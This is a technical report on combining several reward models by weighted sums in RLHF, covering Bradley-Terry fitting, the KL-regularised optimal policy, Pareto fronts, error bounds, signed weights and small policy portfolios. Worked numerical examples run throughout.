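# Combining several reward models by a weighted sum in language-model alignment, and what negative weights change

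## Background: reward models, the KL penalty and weighted sums

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare answers to the same prompt, and a second model, called the reward model, learns from those comparisons to give any answer a numerical score. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well. They usually want an answer to have several qualities, such as being helpful, harmless and short, and may train a separate reward model for each. They then need a single training signal, which they commonly get from a weighted sum, multiplying each score by a weight and adding the results.

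Most published work uses weights that are zero or positive, but the arithmetic also allows negative ones. A developer could put a negative weight on a reward for length to train the model away from long answers. A developer could also combine the rewards through constraints or a non-linear rule instead of a sum. Much of the disagreement over these options depends on a short formula for the best possible trade-off between a high reward and staying close to the original model.

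The formula treats the language model as a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses. Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI paper on the method, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) report that labellers struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores in synthetic tests. They therefore showed labellers four continuations of a text and asked for the best. When the researchers did the task themselves, for sentiment and for summaries of Reddit posts, they still agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks.

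The standard way to handle the noise is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every response has some hidden reward $r^*(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

If two responses have the same reward, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If their rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward response has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 2, it has an 88% chance.

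Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the fitting step. The data are triples of a prompt, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The reward model $r_\phi$ is typically a copy of the language model with one extra linear layer that outputs a number, and training minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

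Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep-learning theory, that this is ordinary logistic regression on reward differences. Each training step widens the gap between the rewards for the preferred and rejected responses, and the push is strongest on pairs that the reward model currently ranks in the wrong order.

For example, suppose a prompt has three possible responses: A is short and helpful, B is long and more helpful, and C is useless. A helpfulness reward model scores them 1, 2 and 0. Under Bradley-Terry, people would prefer B to A 73% of the time, A to C 73% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time. If another reward model scores them 11, 12 and 10, the gaps between scores are the same, so the percentages are too, and we couldn't tell the two reward models apart with any amount of comparison data.

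Adding any quantity $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt to the reward leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged, because $c(x)$ cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. The zero point of a reward model is therefore arbitrary and can differ from prompt to prompt. The preference data gives no basis for comparing a score of 2 on a medical question with a score of 2 on a request for a poem.

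Comparison data does determine the scale of the scores, since scores of 2, 4 and 0 would imply that people prefer B to A 88% of the time instead of 73%. But the scale that Bradley-Terry fixes reflects how much raters agree. If one answer is only slightly better but everybody notices, the gap in scores will be large. Developers also override the fitted scale. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, normalised their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on the original model's outputs. This is harmless with one reward, but with several, readers can't tell how much a weight of 0.5 on one of them matters unless they know how that reward was scaled.

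Zhao treats the model as a local approximation, since real labels also reflect ambiguity, labeler fatigue, the wording of the instructions and disagreement about values. The model is useful because it gives a simple loss.

### The KL penalty and the tilted policy

A reward model has seen only a limited range of responses, and its scores elsewhere are extrapolation. If developers trained the language model on the score alone, it could drift to odd text that happens to score well. They therefore add a penalty for departing from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model as it stood before reward training. The KL-regularised objective for a prompt $x$ is

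$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The first term is the expected reward. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new policy from the reference. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as the new policy puts more probability on responses that are unlikely under the reference. The coefficient $\beta > 0$ sets the strength of the KL penalty, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference.

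Ziegler and colleagues use the KL penalty to keep some randomness in the output and to hold the policy in the region where the reward model is valid. In their style tasks, the penalty was also part of the task itself, because they asked labellers only about style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) adds that the penalty makes the optimisation problem well-posed.

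The objective has an exact solution, and the derivation takes three steps. First, write the reward as $r = \beta \log e^{r/\beta}$ and merge the logarithms into one:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\pi(y \mid x)}.$$

The numerator is positive but does not in general sum to one over responses. So divide it by its sum, the normaliser $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and name the resulting distribution

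$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Substituting this back gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same. The maximum is therefore at $\pi = \pi^*$, and its value is $\beta \log Z(x)$.

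Rafailov and colleagues derive the result in essentially this way, Zhao derives it with a Lagrange multiplier, and the formula already appears in the 2019 OpenAI paper. In *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, Lambert calls $\pi^*$ the "reward-tilted reference", which this report shortens to "tilted policy". The tilted policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

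In the example, the reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and $\beta = 1$. Exponentiating the helpfulness scores 1, 2 and 0 gives multipliers of 2.718, 7.389 and 1. Multiplying each probability by its multiplier gives 1.087, 2.956 and 0.2, which sum to 4.243. Dividing by that sum gives a tilted policy of about 0.256, 0.697 and 0.047.

The optimal policy leaves some probability on the other answers, although B has the highest score. A policy that always answered B would have an expected reward of 2 and a KL penalty of about 0.916, which leaves 1.084. The reference policy already gets 1.2, with no penalty. The tilted policy has an expected helpfulness of 1.649 and a penalty of 0.204, which leaves 1.445, or $\log 4.243$, matching the derivation. Halving $\beta$ to 0.5 moves the policy to about 0.118, 0.874 and 0.008. Doubling it to 2 gives 0.339, 0.559 and 0.103,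 much closer to the reference policy.

Two properties of the formula matter later. First, adding $c(x)$ to every reward for a prompt $x$ leaves the tilted policy unchanged, because it multiplies every product by the same factor $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, which the rescaling removes. Scores of 11, 12 and 10 therefore lead to the same policy as 1, 2 and 0. The KL-regularised optimum thus does not depend on a prompt's zero point, which comparisons leave undetermined. Rafailov and colleagues prove this as a lemma, alongside the matching lemma about preferences.

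The formula also runs backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big].$$

The first two terms in the brackets make up the log-ratio, which is a response's log-probability under the tilted policy minus its log-probability under the reference. For the helpfulness policy, the log-ratios of A, B and C are about −0.445, 0.555 and −1.445. Adding $\log Z = 1.445$ to each recovers the scores 1, 2 and 0. An exactly optimal policy therefore determines its reward, up to a constant for each prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), proposed by Rafailov and colleagues, uses this fact to train the language model directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model. It substitutes the log-ratio for the reward in the Bradley-Terry loss.

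A language model can produce far more responses than anyone could list, so developers approximate the tilted policy $\pi^*$ with a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples responses and adjusts the model step by step. Ziegler and colleagues measured how close this gets to the optimum. They replaced the human labellers with a known sentiment classifier, which let them estimate the optimum by drawing many continuations from the reference policy and reweighting each by $e^{r/\beta}$. After 2 million training continuations, the number in their main experiments, the trained policy was still significantly short of the optimum. More training closed most of the gap. At large KL divergences, estimating the optimum this way was impractical.

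Lambert describes a shift away from the KL penalty in 2026 among recipes for reasoning models and tool-using agents, where the reward often comes from an automatic check of the answer. The GLM-5 recipe removes the KL term, and the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference policy. He attributes the shift to verifiable rewards being much less prone to over-optimisation than learned reward models. The formula for the tilted policy holds only when the penalty is present, so it applies mainly to training on reward models for qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and style.

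### Why developers moved from one reward to several

A comparison records which answer a rater preferred but not why. In Zhao's example, a rater compares two answers to a medical question and picks the more cautious one over a shorter one that omits a critical caveat. The label does not show how much the rater valued caution or concision, so a single reward model has to estimate the weight of each from many such labels.

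A reward model's guess at quality can be wrong in ways that are hard to see from its score. In their summarisation experiments, Ziegler and colleagues told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but did not mention copying. The best-trained models copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles, and labellers preferred their summaries to human-written ones in 96% and 84% of cases, respectively. The researchers took this as a mismatch between the quality they wanted and what labellers evaluated, since checking for copied text is quick. With only one score for quality, a developer has no separate setting to reduce copying without affecting accuracy.

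Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* that a single reward model represents the average labeller, while actual preferences vary widely and one language model can hardly satisfy them all. They describe splitting feedback into dimensions such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, fitting a reward model to each, and weighting these differently to train language models for different groups. Datasets such as BeaverTails, which they use in their safety experiments, support this by providing separate preference labels for helpfulness and harmlessness on each question and answer.

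A developer who reports a single reward may still be combining several. According to *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), the reward in many RLHF deployments is already a combination of criteria with one fixed set of weights. The paper also describes a drawback of fixing the weights. When the KL penalty is weak, the policy concentrates on the responses that score best under those weights, so anyone who would have weighted the criteria differently gets a worse result, unless both weightings rank the same responses highest.

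### Weights, signs and the Pareto front

Linear scalarisation is the formal name for the weighted sum. Given reward models $r_1, \dots, r_d$ and weights $w_1, \dots, w_d$, it defines the combined reward

$$r_w(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i\, r_i(x,y).$$

Maximising a weighted sum of expected rewards is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning on the single reward $r_w$, because expectations add. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) states this equivalence for reinforcement learning in general. Much of the practical appeal is that developers can reuse the standard RLHF pipeline, as Zhou and colleagues note, and most work with several rewards does so. The formula for the tilted policy also carries over, with $r_w$ in place of $r$, and the exponential turns the sum into a product. The arbitrary zero points still do not affect the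 policy, since a weighted sum of constants for a prompt is also constant for that prompt.

Simplex weights are all at least zero and sum to one. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) defines the weights for language-model alignment this way. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) puts the same two conditions on the weights of the objectives it trades off, and handles further preferences as constraints. Zhou and colleagues state only that the weights sum to one, which on its own would allow a pair like 1.5 and −0.5, but their two-objective experiments use weights $1-w$ and $w$ with $w$ between 0 and 1.

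Requiring the weights to sum to one only fixes their overall scale. Multiplying all the weights by 3 has the same effect on the optimum as dividing $\beta$ by 3, so $\beta$ can set the overall strength of the reward. Requiring each weight to be non-negative limits how the rewards can be combined, because no reward can then count against a response. Signed weights drop this restriction, so some may be negative, and training then pushes the corresponding rewards down. Some signed weights also cannot be rescaled to sum to one. For example, weights of 1 and −1 sum to zero at any scale.

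Suppose a second reward model, for verbosity, scores A, B and C at 0, 2 and 0. Tilting the reference policy for verbosity alone, again with $\beta = 1$, gives products of 0.4, 2.956 and 0.2. Dividing each by their sum, 3.556, gives probabilities of about 0.112, 0.831 and 0.056.

| Response | Reference probability | Helpfulness | Verbosity | Tilted for helpfulness | Tilted for verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
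| A (short, helpful) | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.256 | 0.112 |
| B (long, more helpful) | 0.4 | 2 | 2 | 0.697 | 0.831 |
| C (useless) | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.047 | 0.056 |

The policy tilted for verbosity has a higher expected helpfulness (1.775) than the policy tilted for helpfulness (1.649). Both reward models favour B, but the verbosity model scores B two points above A and the helpfulness model only one, so tilting for verbosity moves the policy further toward B. It also produces a larger KL divergence, 0.394 against 0.204, and once the KL penalty is subtracted, the verbosity policy scores lower on the helpfulness objective (1.381 against 1.445). This kind of overlap between rewards makes the weights hard to choose. With weights of 0.5 on each model, the combined scores are 0.5, 2 and 0, and B's lead over A grows from 1 under helpfulness alone to 1.5. With weights of 1 on helpfulness and −0.5 on verbosity,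 the scores are 1, 1 and 0, so A and B tie.

Whether the second weighting is an improvement depends on what the developer wants. Such outcomes are usually compared using terms from multi-objective optimisation. One outcome dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes that no other outcome dominates, so improving one objective from there must make another worse. Suppose the developer wants high helpfulness and low verbosity. Then A dominates C because it is more helpful and no more verbose. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so both are on the front, and to choose between them the developer must decide how much extra length to accept for each extra point of helpfulness.

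For KL-regularised training, the definition has to count closeness to the reference as an objective too. A tilted policy always gives C some probability, because multiplying 0.2 by an exponential never yields zero. Moving that probability to A would raise helpfulness without adding any verbosity, so no tilted policy is on the front for the two rewards alone. But the move would also take the policy further from the reference. Zhou and colleagues account for this by using "Pareto front" to mean a collection of policies, one for each choice of weights, each of them the optimum of the KL-regularised objective for its own weighted sum. Actual training produces an approximation to that collection, which they call an empirical front, and standard RLHF requires a separate training run for every point on it.

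## The case for a weighted sum, and what linear rewards buy in theory

Researchers often call their rewards linear, which can mean two things. Some mean that the target reward, the one they want, is a weighted sum $r_w$ of component rewards, which can be any functions, including large neural networks. We call this the weighted-sum assumption.

Others mean that each reward is linear in a fixed set of features. A feature map $\phi(x,y)$ turns a prompt and response into a list of $m$ numbers, and the reward multiplies each number by a coefficient and adds the results:

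$$r_i(x,y) = \langle \phi(x,y), \theta_i \rangle.$$

Training then only has to find the $m$ coefficients in $\theta_i$. Call this the linear-feature assumption.

A developer can combine rewards by a weighted sum even if they are not linear in any features chosen beforehand, for example by adding up two neural reward models. A single reward can also be linear in its features without being combined with others. When several rewards are linear in the same features, with coefficients $\theta_i$, their sum with weights $w_i$ is linear in those features too, with coefficients $\sum_i w_i \theta_i$. A developer can also treat the scores of finished reward models as the features. The weights are then the coefficients, and the developer can fit them by regression on people's overall preferences.

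The weighted-sum assumption leads to exact statements about optimal policies. The linear-feature assumption mainly reduces the amount of data that a reward model needs.

### Adding rewards multiplies policies

Suppose a developer knows the tilted policy $\pi_i$ for each reward on its own, all with the same $\beta$. Rearranging the formula for $\pi_i$ gives

$$e^{r_i(x,y)/\beta} = Z_i(x)\, \frac{\pi_i(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

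The optimum for the weighted sum multiplies the reference by $e^{r_w/\beta}$, which is the product of the factors $e^{r_i/\beta}$, each raised to the power $w_i$. Substituting the expression above gives the product form:

$$\pi_w \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}} \prod_i \left(\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{w_i} = \;\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1-\sum_i w_i}\, \prod_i \pi_i^{\,w_i}.$$

The normalisers $Z_i(x)$ depend only on the prompt, so the final rescaling absorbs them.

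With simplex weights, the exponent on the reference is zero, and the optimum is a weighted geometric mean of the single-reward optima. In the running example, with both weights at 0.5, multiplying each response's probabilities under the helpfulness and verbosity policies and taking the square root gives 0.170, 0.761 and 0.051 for A, B and C. Dividing by their sum, 0.982, gives 0.173, 0.775 and 0.052. Tilting the reference directly with the combined scores 0.5, 2 and 0 gives the same probabilities. Choosing between the two policies by coin flip would give 0.184, 0.764 and 0.052, which is close but not optimal.

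With weights of 1 and 1, the reference has an exponent of −1. Each single-reward policy already contains one copy of the reference, so multiplying the two policies counts it twice, and the negative exponent removes the extra copy. The result is 0.047, 0.944 and 0.009, the same as when the developer tilts the reference with the summed scores 1, 4 and 0. The derivation doesn't depend on the sign of the weights, so the product form also holds for negative weights.

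Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log-ratio of the combined optimum is the weighted sum of the single-reward log-ratios, plus a constant for each prompt. If the developer trained policy $i$ with its own penalty strength $\beta_i$, that policy's exponent becomes $w_i \beta_i / \beta$. These results hold for exact optima, which real training only approximates, so how well a product of trained models works is an empirical question.

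### Every point on the front has its weights

A weighted sum misses no good compromises between rewards if the policy can be any distribution over responses and the developer wants more of every reward. The argument is standard in convex analysis.

Each reward $r_i$ defines a KL-regularised objective $J_i$, with the same $\beta$ for all. Expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities, and the KL divergence is convex in them, so $J_i$ is concave. Averaging the probabilities of two policies therefore gives a policy that scores at least the average of their scores on every objective.

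Now collect every list of scores $(u_1, \dots, u_d)$ that some policy reaches or exceeds. Concavity makes this set convex. Take a policy $\pi^\circ$ on the Pareto front. No list in the set beats it on every objective, so the set does not overlap with the region of lists that do. Two convex sets that do not overlap have a flat plane between them, and the direction perpendicular to that plane supplies the weights. None of these weights can be negative, because the set contains lists with arbitrarily low scores on any objective, and a negative weight would make such a list look arbitrarily good. The weights are not all zero, so they can be rescaled to sum to one. With those weights $\pi^\circ$ maximises

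$$\sum_i w_i J_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_w] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

which makes it the tilted policy for $r_w$.

Conversely, when $\beta > 0$, every policy that maximises the weighted objective for some simplex weights is on the front. The maximiser is unique for each choice of weights, and a policy that dominated it would score at least as high on the weighted sum, making it a second maximiser. The front therefore consists of exactly the tilted policies for simplex weights.

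The table shows three of these policies for a developer who wants high scores for both helpfulness and verbosity, with $\beta = 1$.

| Weights (helpfulness, verbosity) | Helpfulness objective | Verbosity objective | Raw helpfulness | Raw verbosity | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1.445 | 1.189 | 1.649 | 1.393 | 0.204 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1.425 | 1.253 | 1.722 | 1.549 | 0.297 |
| 0, 1 | 1.381 | 1.269 | 1.775 | 1.663 | 0.394 |

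The average of the top and bottom rows is 1.413 for the helpfulness objective and 1.229 for the verbosity objective. The middle policy scores above both averages because the front curves outward.

The argument assumes that the developer can choose any distribution. Suppose instead that the only choices were the two single-reward policies and a third that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The third policy scores 1.416 and 1.216 on the two objectives, so neither of the others dominates it. But its scores lie below the straight line between theirs, so for any simplex weights one of the other two has a higher weighted sum. A language model with a fixed architecture also can't produce every distribution. It may be able to produce two distributions but not their average, and its scores need not be concave in its parameters.

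The argument also does not apply to a front plotted in raw reward alone. The verbosity policy has the highest raw scores in the table on both rewards, so it becomes the only point on the front, and its larger KL divergence is no longer penalized. Anyone comparing training methods on a plot of raw rewards also needs to know each point's KL divergence.

Dropping the KL penalty from training also makes some policies on the raw front impossible to select by choosing weights. Suppose the developer wants helpfulness and brevity, with brevity scored as negative verbosity, so that A, B and C score 0, −2 and 0. Without a penalty, "always B" is optimal when the weight on helpfulness is above 2/3, and "always A" is optimal when it is below 2/3. A policy that gives each answer half the time is also on the raw front, but it maximises the weighted sum only at exactly 2/3, where every other mixture of A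 and B does equally well. With the KL penalty, each choice of weights has a single optimum, which changes smoothly as the weights change.

### How errors in the component rewards carry over

Reward models contain errors, and a weighted sum adds them up. Suppose each fitted reward $\hat r_i$ differs from the true $r_i$ by at most $\varepsilon$ on every response. The errors in the sum are then at most

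$$|\hat r_w - r_w| \;\le\; \sum_i |w_i|\, |\hat r_i - r_i| \;\le\; \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| \;=:\; \Delta.$$

With simplex weights, which are nonnegative and sum to one, $\Delta = \varepsilon$, so the sum's error never exceeds the bound on its components' errors. With other weights, $\Delta$ can exceed $\varepsilon$. Weights of 1.5 and −0.5 also sum to one, but their absolute values sum to 2, so $\Delta = 2\varepsilon$.

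The next step is from rewards to policies. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proves that if a reward lies between $-B$ and $B$, tilting multiplies or divides the probability of any response by at most $e^{2B/\beta}$. One factor of $e^{B/\beta}$ comes from the reward itself and the other from the normaliser. The same step works for errors. The policy that is optimal for the fitted reward is the truly optimal policy tilted by the error $\hat r_w - r_w$, which lies between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$. The log-probabilities of the two optima therefore differ by at most $2\Delta/\beta$ on any response. The KL divergence is an average of such differences, so

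$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi_w \,\|\, \pi_w) \;\le\; \frac{2\Delta}{\beta} \;=\; \frac{2\varepsilon}{\beta} \sum_i |w_i|.$$

A weaker KL penalty magnifies the effect of reward errors on the policy, but their effect on the objective is less sensitive to $\beta$. The identity that gave the tilted policy shows that using $\hat\pi_w$ in place of $\pi_w$ lowers the objective by exactly $\beta$ times this KL divergence, so the loss is at most $2\Delta$ for any $\beta$.

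These bounds are very loose when the errors are small. We can get a tighter one by moving gradually from the true reward $r_w$ to the fitted reward $\hat r_w$, adding a growing fraction $s$ of the error $e = \hat r_w - r_w$. The KL divergence equals $\int_0^1 s\, \mathrm{Var}_s(e/\beta)\, ds$, where $\mathrm{Var}_s$ is the variance under the policy at stage $s$. Since $e$ lies between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$, its variance is at most $\Delta^2$. The KL divergence is therefore also at most $\Delta^2/(2\beta^2)$, which falls to a quarter when $\Delta$ is halved.

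If the weights are again 0.5 and 0.5, and the fitted sum scores A and C 0.1 too high and B 0.1 too low, the optimal probabilities of A, B and C move from 0.173, 0.775 and 0.052 to 0.201, 0.738 and 0.061. The KL divergence between the two distributions is about 0.0037, which is below both the linear bound of 0.2 and the quadratic bound of 0.005.

The weak point is the premise that the error is at most $\varepsilon$ on every response, because most of a reward model's scores are extrapolations. A guarantee about unseen responses needs an assumption that connects them to the responses in the data.

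### What linear features add when learning from comparisons

Under the linear-feature assumption, each comparison contributes a vector $z = \phi(x,y_w) - \phi(x,y_l)$, the difference between the features of the preferred and rejected responses. Minimising the Bradley-Terry loss is then ordinary logistic regression on these vectors. The loss is convex in the coefficients, so a standard optimiser can find the best fit.

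The uncertainty about an unseen response then depends on which directions the data cover. Let $V$ be the sum of $z z^\top$ over all comparisons, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix, and write $\|u\|_M = \sqrt{u^\top M u}$. If $u$ is the difference between the features of two responses, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds the error in their estimated reward gap:

$$\big|\langle u, \hat\theta - \theta \rangle\big| \;\le\; \|u\|_{V^{-1}}\, \|\hat\theta - \theta\|_V.$$

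Standard theory for logistic regression bounds $\|\hat\theta - \theta\|_V$ by a multiple of $\sqrt{m}$, where the multiple grows with the size of the rewards. The other factor, $\|u\|_{V^{-1}}$, is small when many comparisons differ along the direction $u$ and large when few do.

In the running example, let the features be the helpfulness and verbosity scores, so that A, B and C have features (1, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 0). Suppose raters compare A with C 100 times and A with B 100 times. For the gap between A and C, $\|u\|_{V^{-1}}$ is about 0.1. Suppose we then add a response D with features (2, 0), which is as helpful as B and as short as A. Raters have never compared D with anything, but the factor for the gap between D and C is only 0.2. Without features, the comparisons would contain no information about D. If the raters had instead compared A with C 200 times, the data would cover only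 the helpfulness direction. They would still determine D's reward but would provide almost no information about B's.

The component errors add up in a weighted sum, as before. If raters label the same comparisons for each reward, then $\|\hat\theta_w - \theta_w\|_V$ is at most $\sum_i |w_i|\, \|\hat\theta_i - \theta_i\|_V$. The amount of data needed depends on the number of features and does not increase with the number of possible responses.

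The guarantee fails if the features omit something that people care about. For example, if raters also value accuracy but no feature measures it, the fit can give D a wrong value with high confidence.

A developer can use the uncertainty in two ways. If the dataset is fixed, pessimism lowers the estimated reward of responses along poorly covered directions, because training would otherwise favour responses whose rewards the fit overestimates. If the developer can still collect comparisons, optimism raises the estimates for these responses, so that the model tries them and the raters' comparisons reduce the uncertainty. In the example, pessimism would slightly lower D's estimated reward, while optimism would raise it to encourage the model to try D.

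Computing $\|u\|_{V^{-1}}$ for a large language model is difficult. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids this computation, called value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO). VPO adds a term to the reward-fitting loss. This term depends on the maximum of the KL-regularised objective over all policies under the candidate reward. It favours rewards with a high maximum in the online setting and penalises them in the offline setting.

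That value depends on the reward's arbitrary zero point, so the method first subtracts the average reward of a fixed calibration policy. Using the closed form of the tilted policy, the loss then becomes the DPO loss plus a term that pushes the policy away from the calibration policy in the online setting and towards it in the offline setting.

Under the linear-feature assumption, Chen and colleagues report a guarantee for the online version. Over $T$ rounds, its total regret, meaning the value lost compared with always using the optimal policy, is at most of order

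$$e^{\,2 r_{\max} + r_{\max}/\beta}\, \sqrt{\kappa\, m\, T},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here $r_{\max}$ bounds the size of the coefficient vectors, and $\kappa$ is the largest ratio between the calibration policy's probability for a response and the reference policy's. The average loss per round therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$. But the constant in front can be enormous. With $r_{\max} = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ the exponential is about 400, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it is about 26 billion. A later variant updates the calibration policy during training and avoids the exponential. Its known guarantee covers the simpler setting of multi-armed bandits and has regret that grows faster with $T$.

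Kang asks whether optimism and pessimism are needed at all, and describes earlier results by Wu and colleagues for "greedy" methods, which fit a reward and optimise it with the usual KL penalty and no correction for uncertainty. The regret of these methods grows only like $\log T$ online, and falls like $1/n$ with $n$ offline comparisons. These results cover general classes of rewards, not only linear ones.

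The bound on tilting helps explain why this can work. The probability that a tilted policy assigns to a response differs from the reference's by at most a factor of $e^{2B/\beta}$. When this factor is small, samples from the reference already cover the responses the optimal policy would produce. With $B = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the factor is about 55. At $\beta = 0.1$ it is about $2 \times 10^{17}$, which is too large for the bound to guarantee useful coverage.

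Kang also proves faster rates for the easier goal of identifying only the best response. For this goal, a fitted reward that ranks B highest is good enough, even if the resulting probabilities are inaccurate. The expected loss falls exponentially with the number of offline comparisons, and the total online loss stays bounded however long training runs.

These rates require every reward in the class to have a unique best response that beats the runner-up by a fixed margin. Weighted sums violate this condition when the weights can vary freely and the component rewards have different best responses. With helpfulness and brevity, responses A and B tie when the weight on helpfulness is 2/3, and the margin shrinks to zero as the weight approaches that value. The fast rates therefore apply to a single target reward with a clear margin and do not extend to a family of weightings.

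### The cost of fixing the weights, and small portfolios of policies

The earlier claim that fixing the weights has a drawback under a weak KL penalty rests on a theorem in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*. The theorem compares the trained model with a selector that first learns the user's weights, then picks the best response under those weights from everything the untrained model could produce.

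In the running example, suppose a developer trains on helpfulness alone and a user cares equally about helpfulness and brevity. For that user, A is worth 0.5, and B and C are worth 0. With $\beta = 1$, the trained policy answers A about a quarter of the time and is worth 0.128 to the user, which is 0.372 less than if it always answered A. This shortfall is 0.331 with $\beta = 2$ and 0.441 with $\beta = 0.5$.

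The wrong weights cause only part of this shortfall. A policy trained on the user's own weights with $\beta = 1$ would still fall short by 0.238, because the KL penalty keeps it from always answering A. The wrong weights account for the remaining 0.134, a loss that grows to 0.263 at $\beta = 0.5$. The theorem is less informative about moderate penalties because its benchmark is the best of all possible responses, with no KL penalty.

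The paper also describes conditions that favor training. If the objective is stable and the reward measures it correctly, training never lowers the expected value compared with the reference policy. Training also shifts the work of choosing a response to before deployment. A system that must answer quickly may have time to draw only a few candidates, and a trained model can then beat a selector that would be better in theory. If a developer must fix the weights while uncertain about users, the paper recommends a larger $\beta$ to limit the damage.

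Between one policy for everybody and one for each user lies a small set of policies. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* proves how small such a portfolio can be. Write $J_w(\pi)$ for the KL-regularised objective under weights $w$, and $\mathrm{opt}(w)$ for its highest value. A portfolio is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-approximate if, for every set of simplex weights, it contains a policy with

$$J_w(\pi) \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon)\, \mathrm{opt}(w) - \delta.$$

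Linearity is what makes this possible. For a fixed policy, $J_w(\pi)$ changes linearly with the weights, so a policy that is optimal for one set of weights is nearly optimal for similar ones. The paper's algorithm, PALM, starts from a grid of weights. The grid spaces weights by ratio where they are large and by fixed steps near zero, since an error of 0.05 hardly matters to a weight of 0.9 but doubles a weight of 0.05. With accuracy settings $\mu$ and $\alpha$ and $d$ rewards, the theorem gives

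$$\varepsilon \le 2\mu, \qquad \delta \le 3 d \alpha R_{\max} + 2\mu f_{\max}, \qquad \text{size} \le d\left(2 + \frac{6}{\mu}\log\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)^{d-1},$$

where $R_{\max}$ bounds the total absolute expected reward across all objectives and $f_{\max}$ bounds the penalty.

With $\mu = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the formula gives a worst-case bound of about 557 policies for two rewards and more than 230,000 for three. If each user cares about only a few of the rewards, the bound grows polynomially with the total number of rewards instead of exponentially.

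In practice PALM avoids most of the training runs, again by using linearity. The optimal value $\mathrm{opt}(w)$ is the maximum of functions that are linear in $w$, so it is convex. Its value between two sets of weights cannot exceed the linear interpolation of its values at those weights.

In the running example, the optimal value is 1.445 for helpfulness alone and 1.269 for verbosity alone, so at weights of 0.5 and 0.5 it is at most 1.357. The verbosity policy, which the developer already has, achieves 1.325 at those weights. That is within 2.4% of the upper limit, so a developer who accepts a 3% loss can skip training a policy for those weights. The true optimum is 1.339, so the actual loss is about 1%. PALM trains a new policy only where such checks fail, then removes policies that the others make redundant.

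The experiments covered four tasks. One used full fine-tuning of the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with rewards for brevity and helpfulness, and another fine-tuned the same model with a method that needs less compute. The other two used a decoding-time method that produces answers for new weights without further training. The table gives the largest portfolio for each task.

| Task | Rewards | Weights in the grid | Policies obtained during the search | Policies kept |
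|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR-GSM | 2 | 13 | 6–13 | 3 |
| Safety Alignment | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| Helpful Assistants | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 |
| HelpSteer | 4 (of 19) | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 |

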